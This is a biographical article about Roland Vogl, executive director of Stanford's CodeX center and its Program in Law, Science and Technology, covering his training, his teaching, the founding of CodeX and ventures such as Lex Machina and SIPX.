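# Roland Vogl: from legal training in Austria to executive director of Stanford's CodeX

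## From law student in Innsbruck to program director at Stanford

Roland Vogl, a lawyer trained in Austria, is executive director of two organizations at Stanford Law School in California. One is the Stanford Program in Law, Science and Technology (LST), an umbrella for the school's centers on technology law. The other is CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, which he co-founded. He is also a lecturer in law at the school. Stanford Law School's *Faculty*, the list of teachers for a summer course in August 2026, lists all three titles.

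Legal informatics is the theory and practice of managing legal information, including the technology used to do so. In an interview with Legal Tech Monitor (2019), Vogl divided legal information into facts about the world, such as evidence of who did what and when, and the law itself, such as statutes, rulings and contracts. Computational law is the branch of legal informatics that aims to mechanize legal analysis. It would include a program that uses a tenant's details to work out how much notice the landlord must give, but not a searchable archive of court rulings, which belongs to legal informatics more broadly. Vogl told ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, that computational law includes both systems built on explicit rules and statistical systems that predict how a case will end.

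All of Vogl's degrees are in law, and his first jobs were in European media policy and American intellectual property. He came to informatics after he was laid off and returned to the university he had recently left. The evidence for these years is mostly his recollections in interviews, plus biographies posted by Stanford, and it is weakest on dates.

### Innsbruck, Brussels and a layoff in Silicon Valley

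Vogl comes from Innsbruck, the capital of the Austrian state of Tyrol, and studied law at the city's Leopold-Franzens University. He received his first degree, the Magister iuris (Mag.iur.), in 1998, according to *Roland Vogl*, his current staff page at Stanford Law School. Austrian students start law straight from secondary school, and they needed the Magister before they could train as attorneys or judges.

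Before leaving for the United States, Vogl lived in Brussels, where he worked as a law clerk in the European Commission's directorate-general for audiovisual media, information and communication, and as a press associate at the European Parliament. Stanford lists both jobs without dates. If he held them after graduating, they fit into about a year, because he reached California in 1999. In a 2025 interview on *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast by the law firm Seyfarth, he mainly recalled the parties in Brussels. Stanford's students struck him as "awfully serious" by comparison, and he needed about a year to warm to the place.

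He had come for the Stanford Program in International Legal Studies (SPILS), a one-year research program for people from outside the United States, most of them lawyers. Radermacher (1999), in *The Stanford Programme in International Legal Studies (SPILS)*, described it from the inside, as a fellow shortly before Vogl's time. The program took 12 to 14 fellows a year. They sat two compulsory seminars, one on law as a social phenomenon and one on research methods, and chose three to five advanced courses, at least one of them outside the law school. Most of the year went into a research project under one or two faculty advisers, which ended in a thesis and a public presentation. Technology and intellectual property made up one of the program's four areas of concentration. Radermacher stressed that SPILS did not set out to prepare anyone for the American bar exam or for an American law firm.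 (Vogl went from it to an American law firm all the same.)

Fellows who already had a law degree earned a JSM, or Master of the Science of Law, and Vogl received his in 2000. According to the Robert Crown Law Library, the school's library, students must use empirical methods in the thesis to study a problem that is either international or specific to one country. It is unclear which problem Vogl chose, because neither his Stanford biographies nor his interviews name the subject of his thesis or of the doctoral dissertation he later completed at Innsbruck. The library's collection may also be incomplete, since it consists of copies that authors donated.

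He had planned to go home and join a European firm, but instead he became an intellectual property associate (a salaried lawyer below partner) at Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley firm with technology clients. The job lasted about a year. He told Seyfarth's host that the dot-com crash, the collapse of internet companies that began in 2000, had wiped out Fenwick's business, and that the firm laid off all its first-year associates just after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

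Vogl was recalling these events more than twenty years later, and he had told the story differently before. In *Micha-Manuel Bues Interviews CodeX Executive Director Roland Vogl*, a 2016 interview with the legal technology blogger, he mentioned only that a post opened at Stanford and that he applied for it. There is little reason to doubt the later version, since it is less flattering and fits the dates.

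Innsbruck awarded him the Doctor iuris (Dr.iur.) in 2002, the year after the layoff. Candidates earn this research doctorate by writing a dissertation after the Magister. Many SPILS fellows stayed at Stanford for their doctorates (ten out of twelve in one year, by Radermacher's count), so returning to Innsbruck for his was less usual. He may have finished the dissertation between jobs, or he may have been writing it all along.

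### What the degrees are, and one he does not have

The staff page lists the Magister as a "JD" and the doctorate as a "JSD", which can confuse readers who know the American degrees. Stanford University's bulletin describes the JD, or Doctor of Jurisprudence, as "the first professional degree in law", and American lawyers usually hold one. The JSD, or Doctor of the Science of Law, is a research degree that Radermacher called the law school's equivalent of a PhD.

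Stanford gives no reason for the substitution, but presumably it gives each Austrian degree the name of its closest American counterpart to help readers who don't know what a Magister is. The law school also relies on such equivalents in admitting foreign lawyers, who could hardly enroll otherwise. According to its handbook page *The Master of Laws (LLM) Degree*, it awards the LLM only to people who hold a JD "or its equivalent". The JD and the Magister match only loosely, since Americans take the JD after a bachelor's degree in another subject, whereas an Austrian could finish the Magister without having studied anything else.

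The labels may have misled at least one publication. Li's *CodeX co-founder caught the entrepreneurial bug at Stanford* profiled Vogl for the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, which had picked him for its 2017 class of "Legal Rebels". A biographical note under the article credits him with a JD and a Master of Laws in law, science and technology, both from Stanford, but he has neither. The JD is almost certainly the Innsbruck Magister under its American name. He helped teach the Master of Laws program, but Stanford did not offer it when he was a student. Its first class arrived on September 3, 2002, according to O'Hara (2005) in *Chronology of Stanford Law School 1885-2005*. His only Stanford degree is the JSM, and *A Positive Disruption*, in Stanford Law School's magazine, lists him as "JSM '00".

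### The fellowship

In September 2002, Stanford started two Master of Laws (LLM) programs, which are one-year degrees for people who are already lawyers. One was in corporate governance and the other in law, science and technology. Vogl was the first teaching fellow for the law, science and technology program. A teaching fellow is a junior academic on a short appointment who helps to teach a program and look after its students.

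His boss was Margaret Jane Radin, a specialist in cyberlaw and electronic commerce, who directed the technology degree, as Stanford Magazine's *Campus Notebook* (2002) reported that autumn. An article from Stanford Law School listed nine students in the first technology class, alongside nine in corporate governance and 12 in SPILS. The technology students included an in-house lawyer for Cisco in Argentina, a legal manager from Microsoft China, and a doctoral candidate from Seoul who had translated Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* into Korean. The Cisco lawyer said he had not seen a Master of Laws specializing in technology before. Vogl's first academic job was to help build a new degree for foreign lawyers in much the same position he had been in three years earlier. In his interviews, he says the job taught him that Stanford would let him start things.

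Li dates Vogl's return to Stanford to 2003, which is probably too late. By Vogl's account, he was laid off just after September 2001, and Stanford then went looking for a fellow. He describes building the program and then getting it "kicked off" with its first international class. That class arrived in September 2002, at least four months before he would have started by Li's date. He therefore most likely started between late 2001 and September 2002. The Stanford biographies do not date the appointment, and he could conceivably have joined midway through the first year, but Li's article also lists the wrong degrees, so it is weak evidence against Vogl's account.

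His promotion is harder to date. Vogl recalled on the Seyfarth podcast that some time into the fellowship, the school asked him to become executive director of LST, and "we started the Center for the Digital Economy", which dealt with the law of doing business online. According to O'Hara's chronology, the school announced a Center for E-Commerce within LST on October 23, 2002. The descriptions suggest that this was the same center under an earlier name. If so, either Vogl was promoted within weeks of the first class's arrival or, more plausibly, he conflated two events. By his account, the promotion came before the mid-decade workshop that led to CodeX.

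### What LST is and what he does there

LST was already running when Vogl joined it. Vogl described it to Bues as an academic umbrella, and that is accurate: most of the work goes on in centers with their own names and leaders. Apart from LST's own programs on intellectual property, Stanford Law School's *LLM in Law, Science & Technology* lists six:

- the Stanford Center for the Digital Economy, on the law of electronic commerce
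- the Center for Internet and Society, on how new technology affects free speech, privacy and other public rights
- the Center for Law and the Biosciences
- CodeX
- the Stanford IP Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of intellectual property lawsuits in federal courts
- the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum, which Stanford runs jointly with the University of Vienna

The list still describes the Clearinghouse as a planned database, although the project long ago became Lex Machina, a company now owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis. The program's own page, Stanford Law School's *Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology*, adds a clinic in which students represent nonprofits, inventors and start-ups on innovation policy, and a dataset of 55,000 patent lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2015. For each suit, student researchers determined whether the patent owner made products itself or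 belonged to one of eleven kinds of owner that do not.

Vogl is LST's executive director, and Mark Lemley, a professor of intellectual property law, is its director. Stanford's pages on the program do not explain how they divide the work. At American law schools, a program's faculty director is usually a tenured professor who oversees its academic direction in addition to research and teaching, while the executive director runs it from day to day. Vogl's descriptions of his work fit that pattern, though most of his examples come from CodeX. He asked Larry Kramer, then the dean, for money to hire researchers. He talks with the center's corporate sponsors about their problems and asks a private group of advisers which projects to back. For LST, Stanford Law School's *Understanding U.S. Intellectual Property Law* directs questions about the content of the program's summer course to Vogl by name,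 and questions about registration to a general address.

His academic rank is lecturer. A lecturer is appointed to teach, normally for a fixed term and without tenure, and does not have to produce the research on which universities hire and promote professors. Lemley's entry, Stanford Law School's *Mark Lemley*, lists nine books and 201 articles, and Vogl's job has never required such a record. LST's page lists Vogl under program directors, apart from the professors, though the Master of Laws page lists him under "faculty", in the looser sense of people who teach on the degree.

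The Transatlantic Technology Law Forum is the part of LST most closely connected to Vogl's Austrian background. LST and the University of Vienna's law school set it up in 2004. Microsoft provided a grant to fund it, according to Stanford Law School's *Transatlantic Technology Law Forum*. The forum's premise is that differences between EU and US technology regulation obstruct trade and leave businesses unsure of the law. It runs conferences, courses, research projects and a fellowship program in antitrust, biotechnology, information technology, intellectual property and nanotechnology, and it aims to send recommendations to the European Commission and the US government.

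The University of Vienna's *Stanford-Vienna Transatlantic Technology Law Forum* lists three co-directors: Lemley, Vogl and Siegfried Fina, a Vienna professor of European Union law. Fina's Stanford Law School biography, *Siegfried Fina*, also describes him as a co-founder, a title that doesn't appear in Vogl's biographies. An older biography of Vogl, published with the Bues interview, said he was researching international technology law through the forum. The current staff page doesn't mention the forum, so he may be less active in it than he was.

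### Teaching

Vogl's main course at Stanford has been Legal Informatics, which he taught with Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist who specializes in logic and who co-founded CodeX with him. CodeX's *Courses* first lists the pair in spring 2014, when the course had both a law school and a computer science number. That year's lectures went online, and Slaw's *Summer School Anyone?* described them as eight videos of an hour and a half to two hours each, in three modules. One covered legal documents, including research tools and e-discovery (searching electronic files for evidence in a lawsuit). Another covered systems for running a law practice, such as case management.

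Vogl told Bues that projects took up most of the course. Students from law, business, computer science and engineering worked in mixed groups on a real problem from a legal technology company friendly with CodeX or on an idea of their own. By the 2020–21 academic year, the course had been renamed Computational Law. The new title is narrower and closer to CodeX's research, though CodeX's course list includes no reason for the change. The latest edition listed is from spring 2025, when Megan Ma was a third instructor. CodeX files it under past courses and lists nothing newer, so it is unclear whether the course ran in 2026.

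He has also taught shorter, more applied classes. In 2021–22 he and Margaret Hagan led a policy practicum, a course in which students work on a live policy problem. The practicum, Stanford Law School's *Human-Centered Computable Contracts (808L)*, asked students to test how far computable contracts, whose terms a computer can apply to a given case, could protect consumers. A practicum on insurance followed a year later. Since 2019 he has also helped teach several bootcamps on AI and law, each lasting a few days, with Jay Mandal, a CodeX fellow and former Apple lawyer. In a recent non-credit bootcamp, Stanford Law School's *Stanford Bootcamp*, small teams design a start-up around generative AI and pitch it at a hackathon.

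The summer school is current. Stanford Law School's *Stanford IP Summer School* advertised the eleventh annual session for August 17–21, 2026, on campus and by livestream, with Fina, Lemley and Vogl as program directors. The week-long program teaches lawyers from abroad about American copyright, trademarks, patents and trade secrets, with sessions on licensing, litigation and venture capital. Americans may also attend, and the State Bar of California counts it for 19.5 credits of continuing education.

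Vogl is also a visiting professor at the University of Vienna, where he teaches American intellectual property law. The position seems to be current, since it appears in every recent biography, including Stanford Law School's *Roland Vogl* for a 2026 conference.

Vogl appears to have stopped teaching computational law at Bocconi University in Milan around 2025. An older version of Stanford Law School's staff page, *Roland Vogl*, lists the visiting post, as does a biography the school posted for a 2025 conference. The biography it posted for the 2025 summer school, the 2026 biography and the current staff page all omit Bocconi but keep his visiting post in Vienna. None of these sources gives an end date, and Bocconi may have been left out for other reasons.

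## The founding and running of CodeX

CodeX grew out of guest lectures that Margaret Jane Radin, Vogl's boss in the technology law program, gave in Michael Genesereth's computer science class to explain legal concepts. In the mid-2000s Radin, Genesereth, Vogl and a few others spent a weekend discussing how technology could help the legal system work better, and they decided to start a research center. Vogl gave this account to Bues in 2016 and, with small differences, to Seyfarth in 2025.

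The group at the workshop included Joshua Walker and Harry Surden. Walker was an intellectual property litigator who had coordinated the first working database for prosecutors of the Rwandan genocide. Surden had written software for Bloomberg and Cisco before studying law at Stanford.

Until then, LST had mostly worked on legal questions about technology, such as whether a file-sharing service infringes copyright. The workshop was about using technology in legal work. Genesereth had already worked with researchers in AI and law in the 1980s, but by the 2000s the field was in what Vogl calls an "AI winter", a long slump in interest. The group thought it was time to try again because the internet had made far more data available and there were better methods for writing legal rules in a form that computers can process.

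Vogl proposed the name, which combines legal code and computer code. He also had in mind the Code of Hammurabi, an early set of written laws. In 2025 he added that several Stanford centers of the period had an X in their names, including BioX and MediaX.

He then asked Larry Kramer, the dean, for money to hire researchers. Funding the work was a risk because the field had already disappointed people once, but the law school had a precedent. Joseph Grundfest, a professor of securities law, had built a public database of securities class actions there. Kramer agreed, and Surden became one of the center's first fellows (the first, as Vogl remembers it).

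### Founders and directors

Sources differ on who founded CodeX. Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX’s 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership* names Vogl and Genesereth as part of a larger team. Campus Technology's *Stanford Law School Launches IP Litigation Clearinghouse* (2008) calls Walker "founder of CodeX", and Stanford Law School's *Harry Surden* counts Surden among the original founders. None of these sources lists Radin as a founder, although Vogl's own account starts with her. Vogl can fairly be called one of several co-founders.

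Genesereth is the research director of CodeX and Vogl the executive director, according to Stanford Law School's *CodeX at 20*. CodeX's central research idea, writing laws as explicit rules that a computer can reason with, belongs to Genesereth's field, and he runs Stanford's Logic Group, according to Stanford Law School's *Michael Genesereth*. Vogl raised the money, hired people, chose projects and built the community around the center. He has also done some research. BaCaTeC's *Dr. Roland Vogl* lists him on a 2008 project about a software agent for data security law and a 2016 project on blockchains and computational law.

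### When CodeX started

Stanford dates CodeX to 2005. It celebrated the center's twentieth anniversary in April 2025, and an earlier profile of Vogl on Stanford Law School's website gives the same starting year. Li, however, wrote in the ABA Journal that Vogl co-founded CodeX in 2008. Bues also implied 2008 when he asked Vogl in 2016 why he had co-founded the center "almost eight years ago", and Vogl did not correct the date.

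CodeX already had a fellow and a research program in 2006, so the ABA Journal's date of 2008 is too late. Surden's CV lists a CodeX fellowship from 2006 to 2008, a 2006–07 grant shared with Genesereth for work on computer-assisted legal compliance in the design of facilities, and a 2007 conference paper with Genesereth on the complexity of representing laws.

The evidence for 2005 is thinner, resting on Stanford's later count and Vogl's memory. Vogl thought he had hired Surden in "2005 or so", but Surden was clerking for a federal judge until 2006. Vogl also remembers Mark Lemley, an early supporter, as having recently come from Berkeley, which suggests an earlier date because Lemley left Berkeley in June 2004. There was most likely a workshop in about 2005 and a working center by 2006. Wikipedia's *Stanford CodeX Center* also gives 2006 as the founding year.

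CodeX used to have a different subtitle, the Stanford Center for Computers and Law, so a relaunch under the present name could in principle explain 2008. It doesn't, because the old name lasted too long. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society was still using it on a web page archived in January 2009, and so was GovLoop, a site for government employees, in a post about a conference in April 2011. The new name was in use by April 2012, when Durusau (2012), in *CodeX*, quoted the center's website. (Wikipedia dates the change to 2016, at least four years too late.)

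Vogl more likely took over as executive director in about 2008. The legal research company Fastcase wrote, in a citation honoring him, that he joined Stanford in 2003 and became executive director of CodeX five years later. Walker held the post before him and is described as the center's "Founding Executive Director" in a Stanford Law School conference biography. By December 2008 Walker was running a large database project that soon became a company, which would have been a natural time to hand over the post. Profile writers may then have confused the year Vogl took charge with the year CodeX started. This explanation is partly guesswork. Fastcase's date for his arrival at Stanford is probably too late, and according to Stanford's anniversary article, he led CodeX for all twenty years.

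### How the center works

In 2012, according to the website text that Durusau copied, CodeX had a core of full-time employees, joined by Stanford faculty and students and by professionals from affiliated organizations. Its projects fell into three areas:

- legal document management, such as searching case law or the files in a lawsuit
- legal infrastructure, meaning platforms that connect lawyers, clients and government
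- computational law

The center's home page at Stanford Law School still lists computational law, but "augmented legal practice" (tools that help people in the legal system do their work) and "legal analytics" (statistical study and prediction of what the law does) have replaced the other two areas. CodeX's stated aim, which has hardly changed, is to empower everyone in the legal system, including people who have to find and follow the rules without a lawyer.

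Vogl told Seyfarth that CodeX does research, teaches and brings people together. It began bringing people together when he and his colleagues noticed that students, and later people from industry, were working separately on similar problems, and invited them to a weekly meeting. By 2016 entrepreneurs and academics were presenting their projects there every week, and CodeX was also running short "lightning rounds" of presentations at legal technology trade shows in New York and San Francisco. Vogl says nobody planned for the center to become such a hub.

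Companies and law firms can join as affiliates, and they help pay for the center's events. Supporters and affiliates funded the 2025 conference, according to Stanford Law School's *CodeX FutureLaw 2025*. Vogl's conversations with them also help him look for the next big project.

Vogl has few formal rules for choosing CodeX projects. A project must have a legal and a technological component. It also needs funding, since CodeX has to pay the students it hires, and Vogl admits to being "opportunistic" when a partner arrives with money for something specific. Beyond that, he mostly looks at the people involved. He told ROSS Intelligence that the right team will find a way even when the path to a product is unclear. He compares himself to a venture capitalist with a looser definition of return. He considers a project successful if it inspires people or teaches them something about legal technology,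 whether or not it makes money.

The podcast's host asked Vogl whether he tries to balance projects for consumers, courts, law schools and companies. Vogl said that it would be nice to have a master plan, "but quite frankly, we don't", and that he should be more intentional about it.

CodeX has a broad mission, but if it waits for people to bring ideas and money, it will tend to get projects that suit those who have money. In 2016 Vogl told Bues that he wanted to do more on access to justice, because many Americans cannot afford a lawyer. By 2025 he was arguing that law firms often try new technology first because they can pay for it. He said it should then spread to groups such as legal aid offices, "at least in theory", but gave no example of that happening.

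### Lex Machina and the incubator question

Lex Machina, a company that sells data on lawsuits, grew out of a professor's research at Stanford. In about 2005, Lemley was frustrated with debates over patent policy in which one person would say patent suits made up half of all lawsuits and another would say 1 percent. No reliable database existed to settle the matter. According to Stanford Law School's *IP Clearinghouse Launched*, he and Matt Lynde of Cornerstone Research conceived one, the Intellectual Property Litigation Clearinghouse, and modeled it on Grundfest's. Cornerstone, technology companies such as Intel and Qualcomm, and two law firms paid for it.

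Work on the database began in 2006 under Walker. The team logged more than 35,000 hours of work, much of it manual, and Walker personally reviewed every patent trial since 2000. When the database opened to the public in December 2008, it held 23,000 patent cases, and Lemley was already using it for research. He told Campus Technology that only 2 to 3 percent of the cases involved copying, contrary to the common view of patent suits as a remedy against theft.

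By then the database cost more to maintain and expand than Lemley could raise. In January 2010 Stanford Law School (2010) announced that a private company, Lex Machina, would take it over, with Walker as chief executive. The company would sell a commercial version and keep a free one for academics, judges, policymakers and journalists. Law firms and technology companies invested, and Stanford kept a stake. Legal Talk Network's *Code X Stanford Law's Hotbed of Legal Technology Startups* (2013) reported a second funding round of $4.8 million. By early 2016 LexisNexis had bought the company.

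Vogl lists Lex Machina among CodeX's greatest successes, but his own part in it seems to have been small. The 2010 announcement credits Lemley with the idea and Walker and George Gregory with building the system, and does not mention Vogl. It names LST as the developer, though, so Vogl may have helped as its executive director. A later article in Stanford Law School's magazine says only that the project had CodeX's "expert help".

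Vogl told ROSS Intelligence that Stanford takes equity only in companies that its faculty or staff create with more than incidental use of the university's resources. Lex Machina clearly met this condition, which explains Stanford's stake in it. Companies started by students generally do not meet it, and they make up much of the list of start-ups associated with CodeX.

One of them is Ravel Law, which displayed search results as maps of related cases. Daniel Lewis thought of it in his second year at Stanford Law School, while researching a case for a nonprofit, and founded it with his classmate Nik Reed. They took a venture capital course at the law school and a start-up course at Stanford's design school, came second in a university business plan competition, and got their funding three days before the 2012 bar exam. Vogl describes CodeX as a sounding board for Ravel and for the legal research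 company Casetext. That seems about right for Ravel, since its founders had plenty of other help on campus.

Vogl has said for years that CodeX is not an incubator. He told Li that it "may be an incubator of ideas" but that being an incubator in the usual Silicon Valley sense was never part of its mission. In 2025 he contrasted it with Y Combinator, which funds young companies in return for shares.

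In a 2010 announcement, Stanford described Lex Machina as probably the first case of an American law school "incubating a commercial venture" the way an engineering department would. ALM called CodeX an "aggressive incubator" in the headline of a 2013 press release, *Law Technology News Profiles Stanford Law School's Center for Legal Informatics*. In the release, Monica Bay, the magazine's editor, said at least five start-ups had come out of the law school since 2009. ALM was promoting its own magazine's cover story, so the word "aggressive" should carry little weight.

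Vogl is right about the money. CodeX does not invest in companies, and where Stanford holds shares, it does so under a university rule. His claim that the start-ups were never part of the plan is less convincing. In a video for the anniversary, Kramer recalled that people would bring ideas to CodeX and "we would help nurture these ideas and take them out into the world". Like Vogl, Kramer was looking back over twenty years, but he was the dean who approved the center's funding. The center has since moved closer to being an incubator. By 2025, three of its hackathons had included a track in which past participants present their work to venture capitalists.

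### Growth since 2013

The center's annual conference, FutureLaw, started in 2013 or 2014. Forbes' *AI Is Becoming Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) called the 2026 conference the thirteenth, so the first was in 2014 if the center held one every year, or in 2013 if it missed a year. The conference used to last a single day, but by 2025 it was the main event of a week of workshops and competitions.

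The hackathon has become the largest of these. Teams have a day or two to build a working prototype of a legal tool that uses large language models. CodeX ran its first in 2023, and Stanford believes it was the first anywhere to combine language models and law. About 400 people took part in 2025, including close to 80 Stanford students. Hude, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) organized a similar event at King's College, Cambridge, and cite CodeX as the inspiration in *The Inaugural Large Language Models (LLM) x Law Hackathon*.

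It is unclear how much the hackathon grew in 2026. Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026) puts attendance at more than 600. Stanford University's *Students hack their way to award-winning copyright tool* (2026), which the law school originally published, puts it at more than 300. The higher number may include registrants who didn't come, or mentors and judges, but neither article explains how the organizers counted.

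The winning entry in 2026, ClauseWise, was close to CodeX's original interests. Stanford Law School's *2026 LLM x Law Hackathon #6 Winners* (2026) describes it as a program that turns a contract into structured rules about amounts, dates and conditions. It applies these rules to a set of facts, such as a late payment, to work out who owes what. It then translates the rules back into English without a language model, so that a lawyer can check them. The runner-up was a phone service that tells people who have just been arrested what their rights are and what happens next. It would make money by referring callers to law firms.

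Computable contracts were also the subject of the center's biggest recent research effort, a three-year project on insurance. Insurance policies suit this approach because they consist largely of conditions. A policy might pay for a hospital stay only if the customer was admitted after a certain date and the cause is not on a list of exclusions. If the insurer writes those conditions as code, a computer can apply them to a claim. Vogl, Genesereth and Surden worked on the project with several outside law professors, according to Stanford Law School's *CodeX Insurance Initiative People*. Vogl told Seyfarth in 2025 that the project had used a lot of the center's resources and was wrapping up. He said it had made "some important advances" and might lead to a spin-off, but he did not specify the advances.

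FutureLaw Week 2026 kept the previous year's format and included a second United Nations "AI for Good" conference on law, sponsored by the law firm DLA Piper, a CodeX affiliate. At the main conference on April 16, the center gave its annual CodeX Prize to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how government agencies use AI. The next day, CodeX and the law firm Three Crowns hosted Stanford Law School's *Generative Legal 2026*, an invitation-only meeting for senior lawyers, technologists, investors and academics. CodeX is now part of the law school's AI Initiative, which coordinates the work of the school's AI centers, labs and clinics. The next FutureLaw Week runs from March 29 to April 2, 2027.

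Vogl's awards have come mainly from the legal technology business. The ABA Journal put him on its "Legal Rebels" list in 2017, and Fastcase named him to the Fastcase 50, which honors innovators in law. Fastcase cited his work on new ways of using legal information and called CodeX "a hotbed of legal innovation". Researchers have recognized him with a seat on the executive committee of the International Association for AI and Law (IAAIL), which he has held since 2022. IAAIL's *Roland Vogl (Returning Member-at-large)* (2023) lists him as returning for another term.

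## The Stanford Intellectual Property Exchange and his other companies

Vogl told Seyfarth that the first CodeX project that "really got me going" came from outside the law school. MediaX, a Stanford center that pairs researchers with companies, had asked for proposals on what people would soon call user-generated content. Vogl remembers AOL Time Warner as the company behind the request and says it was complaining about people pirating its material. He decided that piracy was essentially a problem of transaction costs, the time and money it takes to make a deal, on top of the price. He reasoned that licenses were too hard to get, and that people would not pirate if getting one took no effort.

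### The transaction cost argument

In a hypothetical case, a student wants ten seconds of an old news broadcast for a documentary. The clip is worth $60 to her, and the broadcaster would accept $20. But finding out who owns the footage, reaching the right person and having someone check the agreement costs her another $150 in time and fees. Because the total would be $170, she drops the clip or copies it without asking, and the broadcaster gets nothing either way. If software cut the $150 to $1, she would pay $21 in total and the broadcaster would earn $20.

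MediaX awarded the grant to LST, with Radin as principal investigator. She had written the proposal with Vogl and a law student, JuNelle Harris. Vogl, Walker and colleagues finished the resulting report, *A Legal Framework for Consumer Publication on the Internet*, in September 2006. It lists Walker as CodeX's executive director and Vogl only as a member, which supports the view that Vogl took over the post later. Vogl's introduction focuses more on amateurs than on media companies. It opens with a German podcaster, a daily video blog made on a consumer camera, and a 17-year-old whose webcam video about a breakup drew 155,000 views. Such people could reach a worldwide audience, but they risked a lawsuit whenever they used someone else's work.

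One of Vogl's examples doesn't fit the argument. In 2004 the filmmaker Robert Greenwald offered to pay NBC for a one-minute clip of President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war. NBC refused because the clip was "not very flattering to the president", and Greenwald used it anyway. NBC would still have refused if Greenwald had had a faster way to ask. Cheap licensing also wouldn't solve the problem of people who won't pay even $21.

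The Stanford Intellectual Property Exchange, or SIPX, did not yet exist. Vogl called it a "typical law school hypothetical". The researchers imagined an online marketplace and worked out what legal problems it would face. Owners would attach their terms to each work, and software would find material for a user, help negotiate the license and pass on royalties. A doctoral student studied whether a contract between two programs is enforceable, and Surden wrote about when a platform is liable for what its users post. Walker titled his chapter "Lex Machina", the name the litigation database company later took.

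Creative Commons, a nonprofit, already offered standard licenses that let people reuse a work for free on certain conditions. Vogl expected these licenses to meet only part of the need, because many creators want to be paid. He thought a future in which all content was free was both unlikely and undesirable.

### From video clips to course readings

Vogl later described the idea as a "copyright clearance engine" that could license even small snippets of music or video. After the report, the team built a prototype, found new partners, and turned to university course readings. One partner was Konica Minolta, which was developing a print-on-demand system with MediaX. It let students order printed coursepacks, bound collections of readings used in many American courses.

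SIPX started clearing the rights for these at Stanford in April 2011. CodeX's *Stanford Intellectual Property Exchange* dates the first trial to that fall, but Staines (2014), in *Stewardship of Knowledge*, and two other accounts from people who worked on SIPX date it to the spring. By then, donors had supported the research with gifts that Bob Weinschenk, who became SIPX's chief executive, put at $2.5 million in The Scholarly Kitchen's *An Interview with Bob Weinschenk, CEO of SIPX* (2013).

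*Addressing the Copyright Law Barrier in Higher Education* (Vogl, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes the many transaction costs of sharing course readings. To share an article, a professor had to identify the owner, find an address, ask permission, learn the price, collect the money from the class or pay it personally, and send it on. The professor had to repeat these steps for every other article, and usually again the next time the course ran. Stanford warned professors on its course website to allow four to six weeks.

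Students also often paid for articles that their university library had already licensed. The commercial services that assembled coursepacks could not see the library's agreements and had no direct incentive to check.

This added a second purpose to the project. It was meant to get more people to pay for content, and piracy was still a concern because professors often uploaded articles without permission. Now it also kept people from paying twice for the same content.

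### What happened when a teacher assigned a reading

In their white paper, Vogl and his co-authors call the method "license filtering". Before offering to sell a license, SIPX checked whether the reader already had the right to use the text. Once the company was selling the service, assigning a reading worked roughly like this:

1. The teacher searched for an article from inside the university's course website, by title, keyword or identifying number.
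2. SIPX checked whether the text was in the public domain, for instance because its copyright had expired.
3. If it wasn't, SIPX looked for a free license, such as an open-access or Creative Commons one.
4. It then looked for rights that someone had already paid for, including the library's subscriptions. The subscription had to cover the planned use, since permission to read an article online may not include permission to print it in a coursepack.
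5. If it found nothing, it showed the owner's price. The teacher could still switch to a cheaper reading.
6. The teacher gave the class a link. Students opened it, paid if they had to, and got the text, usually from the publisher's website but sometimes from SIPX directly.

The service drew most on CodeX's research in the fourth step. Library agreements are long legal documents with differing terms, which the team had to turn into data that a computer could check. It worked with Stanford's library on this.

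The filters that the white paper describes do not include fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts apply the rule by weighing four factors case by case, which makes it hard to automate. Vogl and his co-authors acknowledge that a professor who needs only part of an article may not need a license. In principle, SIPX could therefore have sold a class a license it did not need. A reader commenting on the Scholarly Kitchen interview warned that SIPX would go out of business if research libraries won their argument that fair use covers most classroom copying.

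SIPX charged universities a small set-up fee but no subscription. It added a flat fee only to each reading that required a royalty, and took a small fee from publishers it dealt with directly. By mid-2013 it had signed more than 30 publishers, which accounted for about 30% of scholarly books and journals. The publishers included Nature Publishing Group and the Association for Computing Machinery, according to Library Journal's *SIPX Launches Content, Copyright Service*.

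For most other material, SIPX relied on the Copyright Clearance Center, an established agent for more than 16,000 publishers. Another commenter on the interview could not see what SIPX offered that the Center didn't. Weinschenk replied that SIPX complemented the Center's services by putting them inside the course websites that teachers already used and showing free material alongside them.

### The company and its sale

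SIPX incorporated in spring 2012. Lee wrote in a summary for the Coalition for Networked Information, a digital scholarship group, that the company completed its separation from Stanford and closed its first round of institutional investment that October. Stanford licensed the core technology and patents to the company and was one of its many investors.

Vogl was a co-founder and sat on the board, but other people ran the business. Weinschenk had joined by December 2011. Franny Lee, who seems to have been the co-founder closest to the product, had worked on SIPX at CodeX and co-written the white paper. She was the company's vice president for university relations and product development.

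Weinschenk predicted that massive open online courses (MOOCs), which enrolled tens of thousands of people around the world, would be "an explosive part of our business". Library subscriptions don't cover students from outside the university, so the big course platforms were leaving copyrighted readings out. SIPX could sell these students individual articles, at lower prices in poorer countries if the publisher agreed. The prediction may have been too optimistic, although SIPX still had a version for MOOCs in October 2015, according to Campus Technology's *ProQuest SIPX Debuts New Course Material Tools* (2015).

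By then SIPX belonged to ProQuest, which sells databases and other research tools to libraries. On April 8, 2015, ProQuest announced that it had bought the company through its affiliate Bowker, and put Lee in charge of it (ProQuest, 2015). She was still general manager the following January (ProQuest, 2016). The companies did not disclose the terms (*ProQuest Acquires SIPX*, Library Journal), so it is unclear how much Stanford or the founders made from the sale.

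ProQuest then bought Ex Libris, a library software company, and moved SIPX into the new Ex Libris unit, Knowledgespeak reported. In December 2016, Ex Libris combined SIPX with its existing reading-list product, Leganto, for North American universities, according to its announcement, *Leganto powered by SIPX* (2016). Students would see either a price or a link to view the text for free on a reading list, and both led to the SIPX website, according to Ex Libris' *Leganto Release Notes January 2017* (2017).

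The last clear sign of SIPX in use is the Vanderbilt MPH Program's *SIPX* (2017), a guide for the university's public health degree. Leganto is still on sale, as Ex Libris' *Leganto* shows, but it is unclear whether it still uses any of SIPX's technology.

### How much students saved

When ProQuest announced the purchase, it said that students had saved 20 to 35 percent on average. It credited the savings to readings that were free or already in the library, but did not explain how it had calculated the figure.

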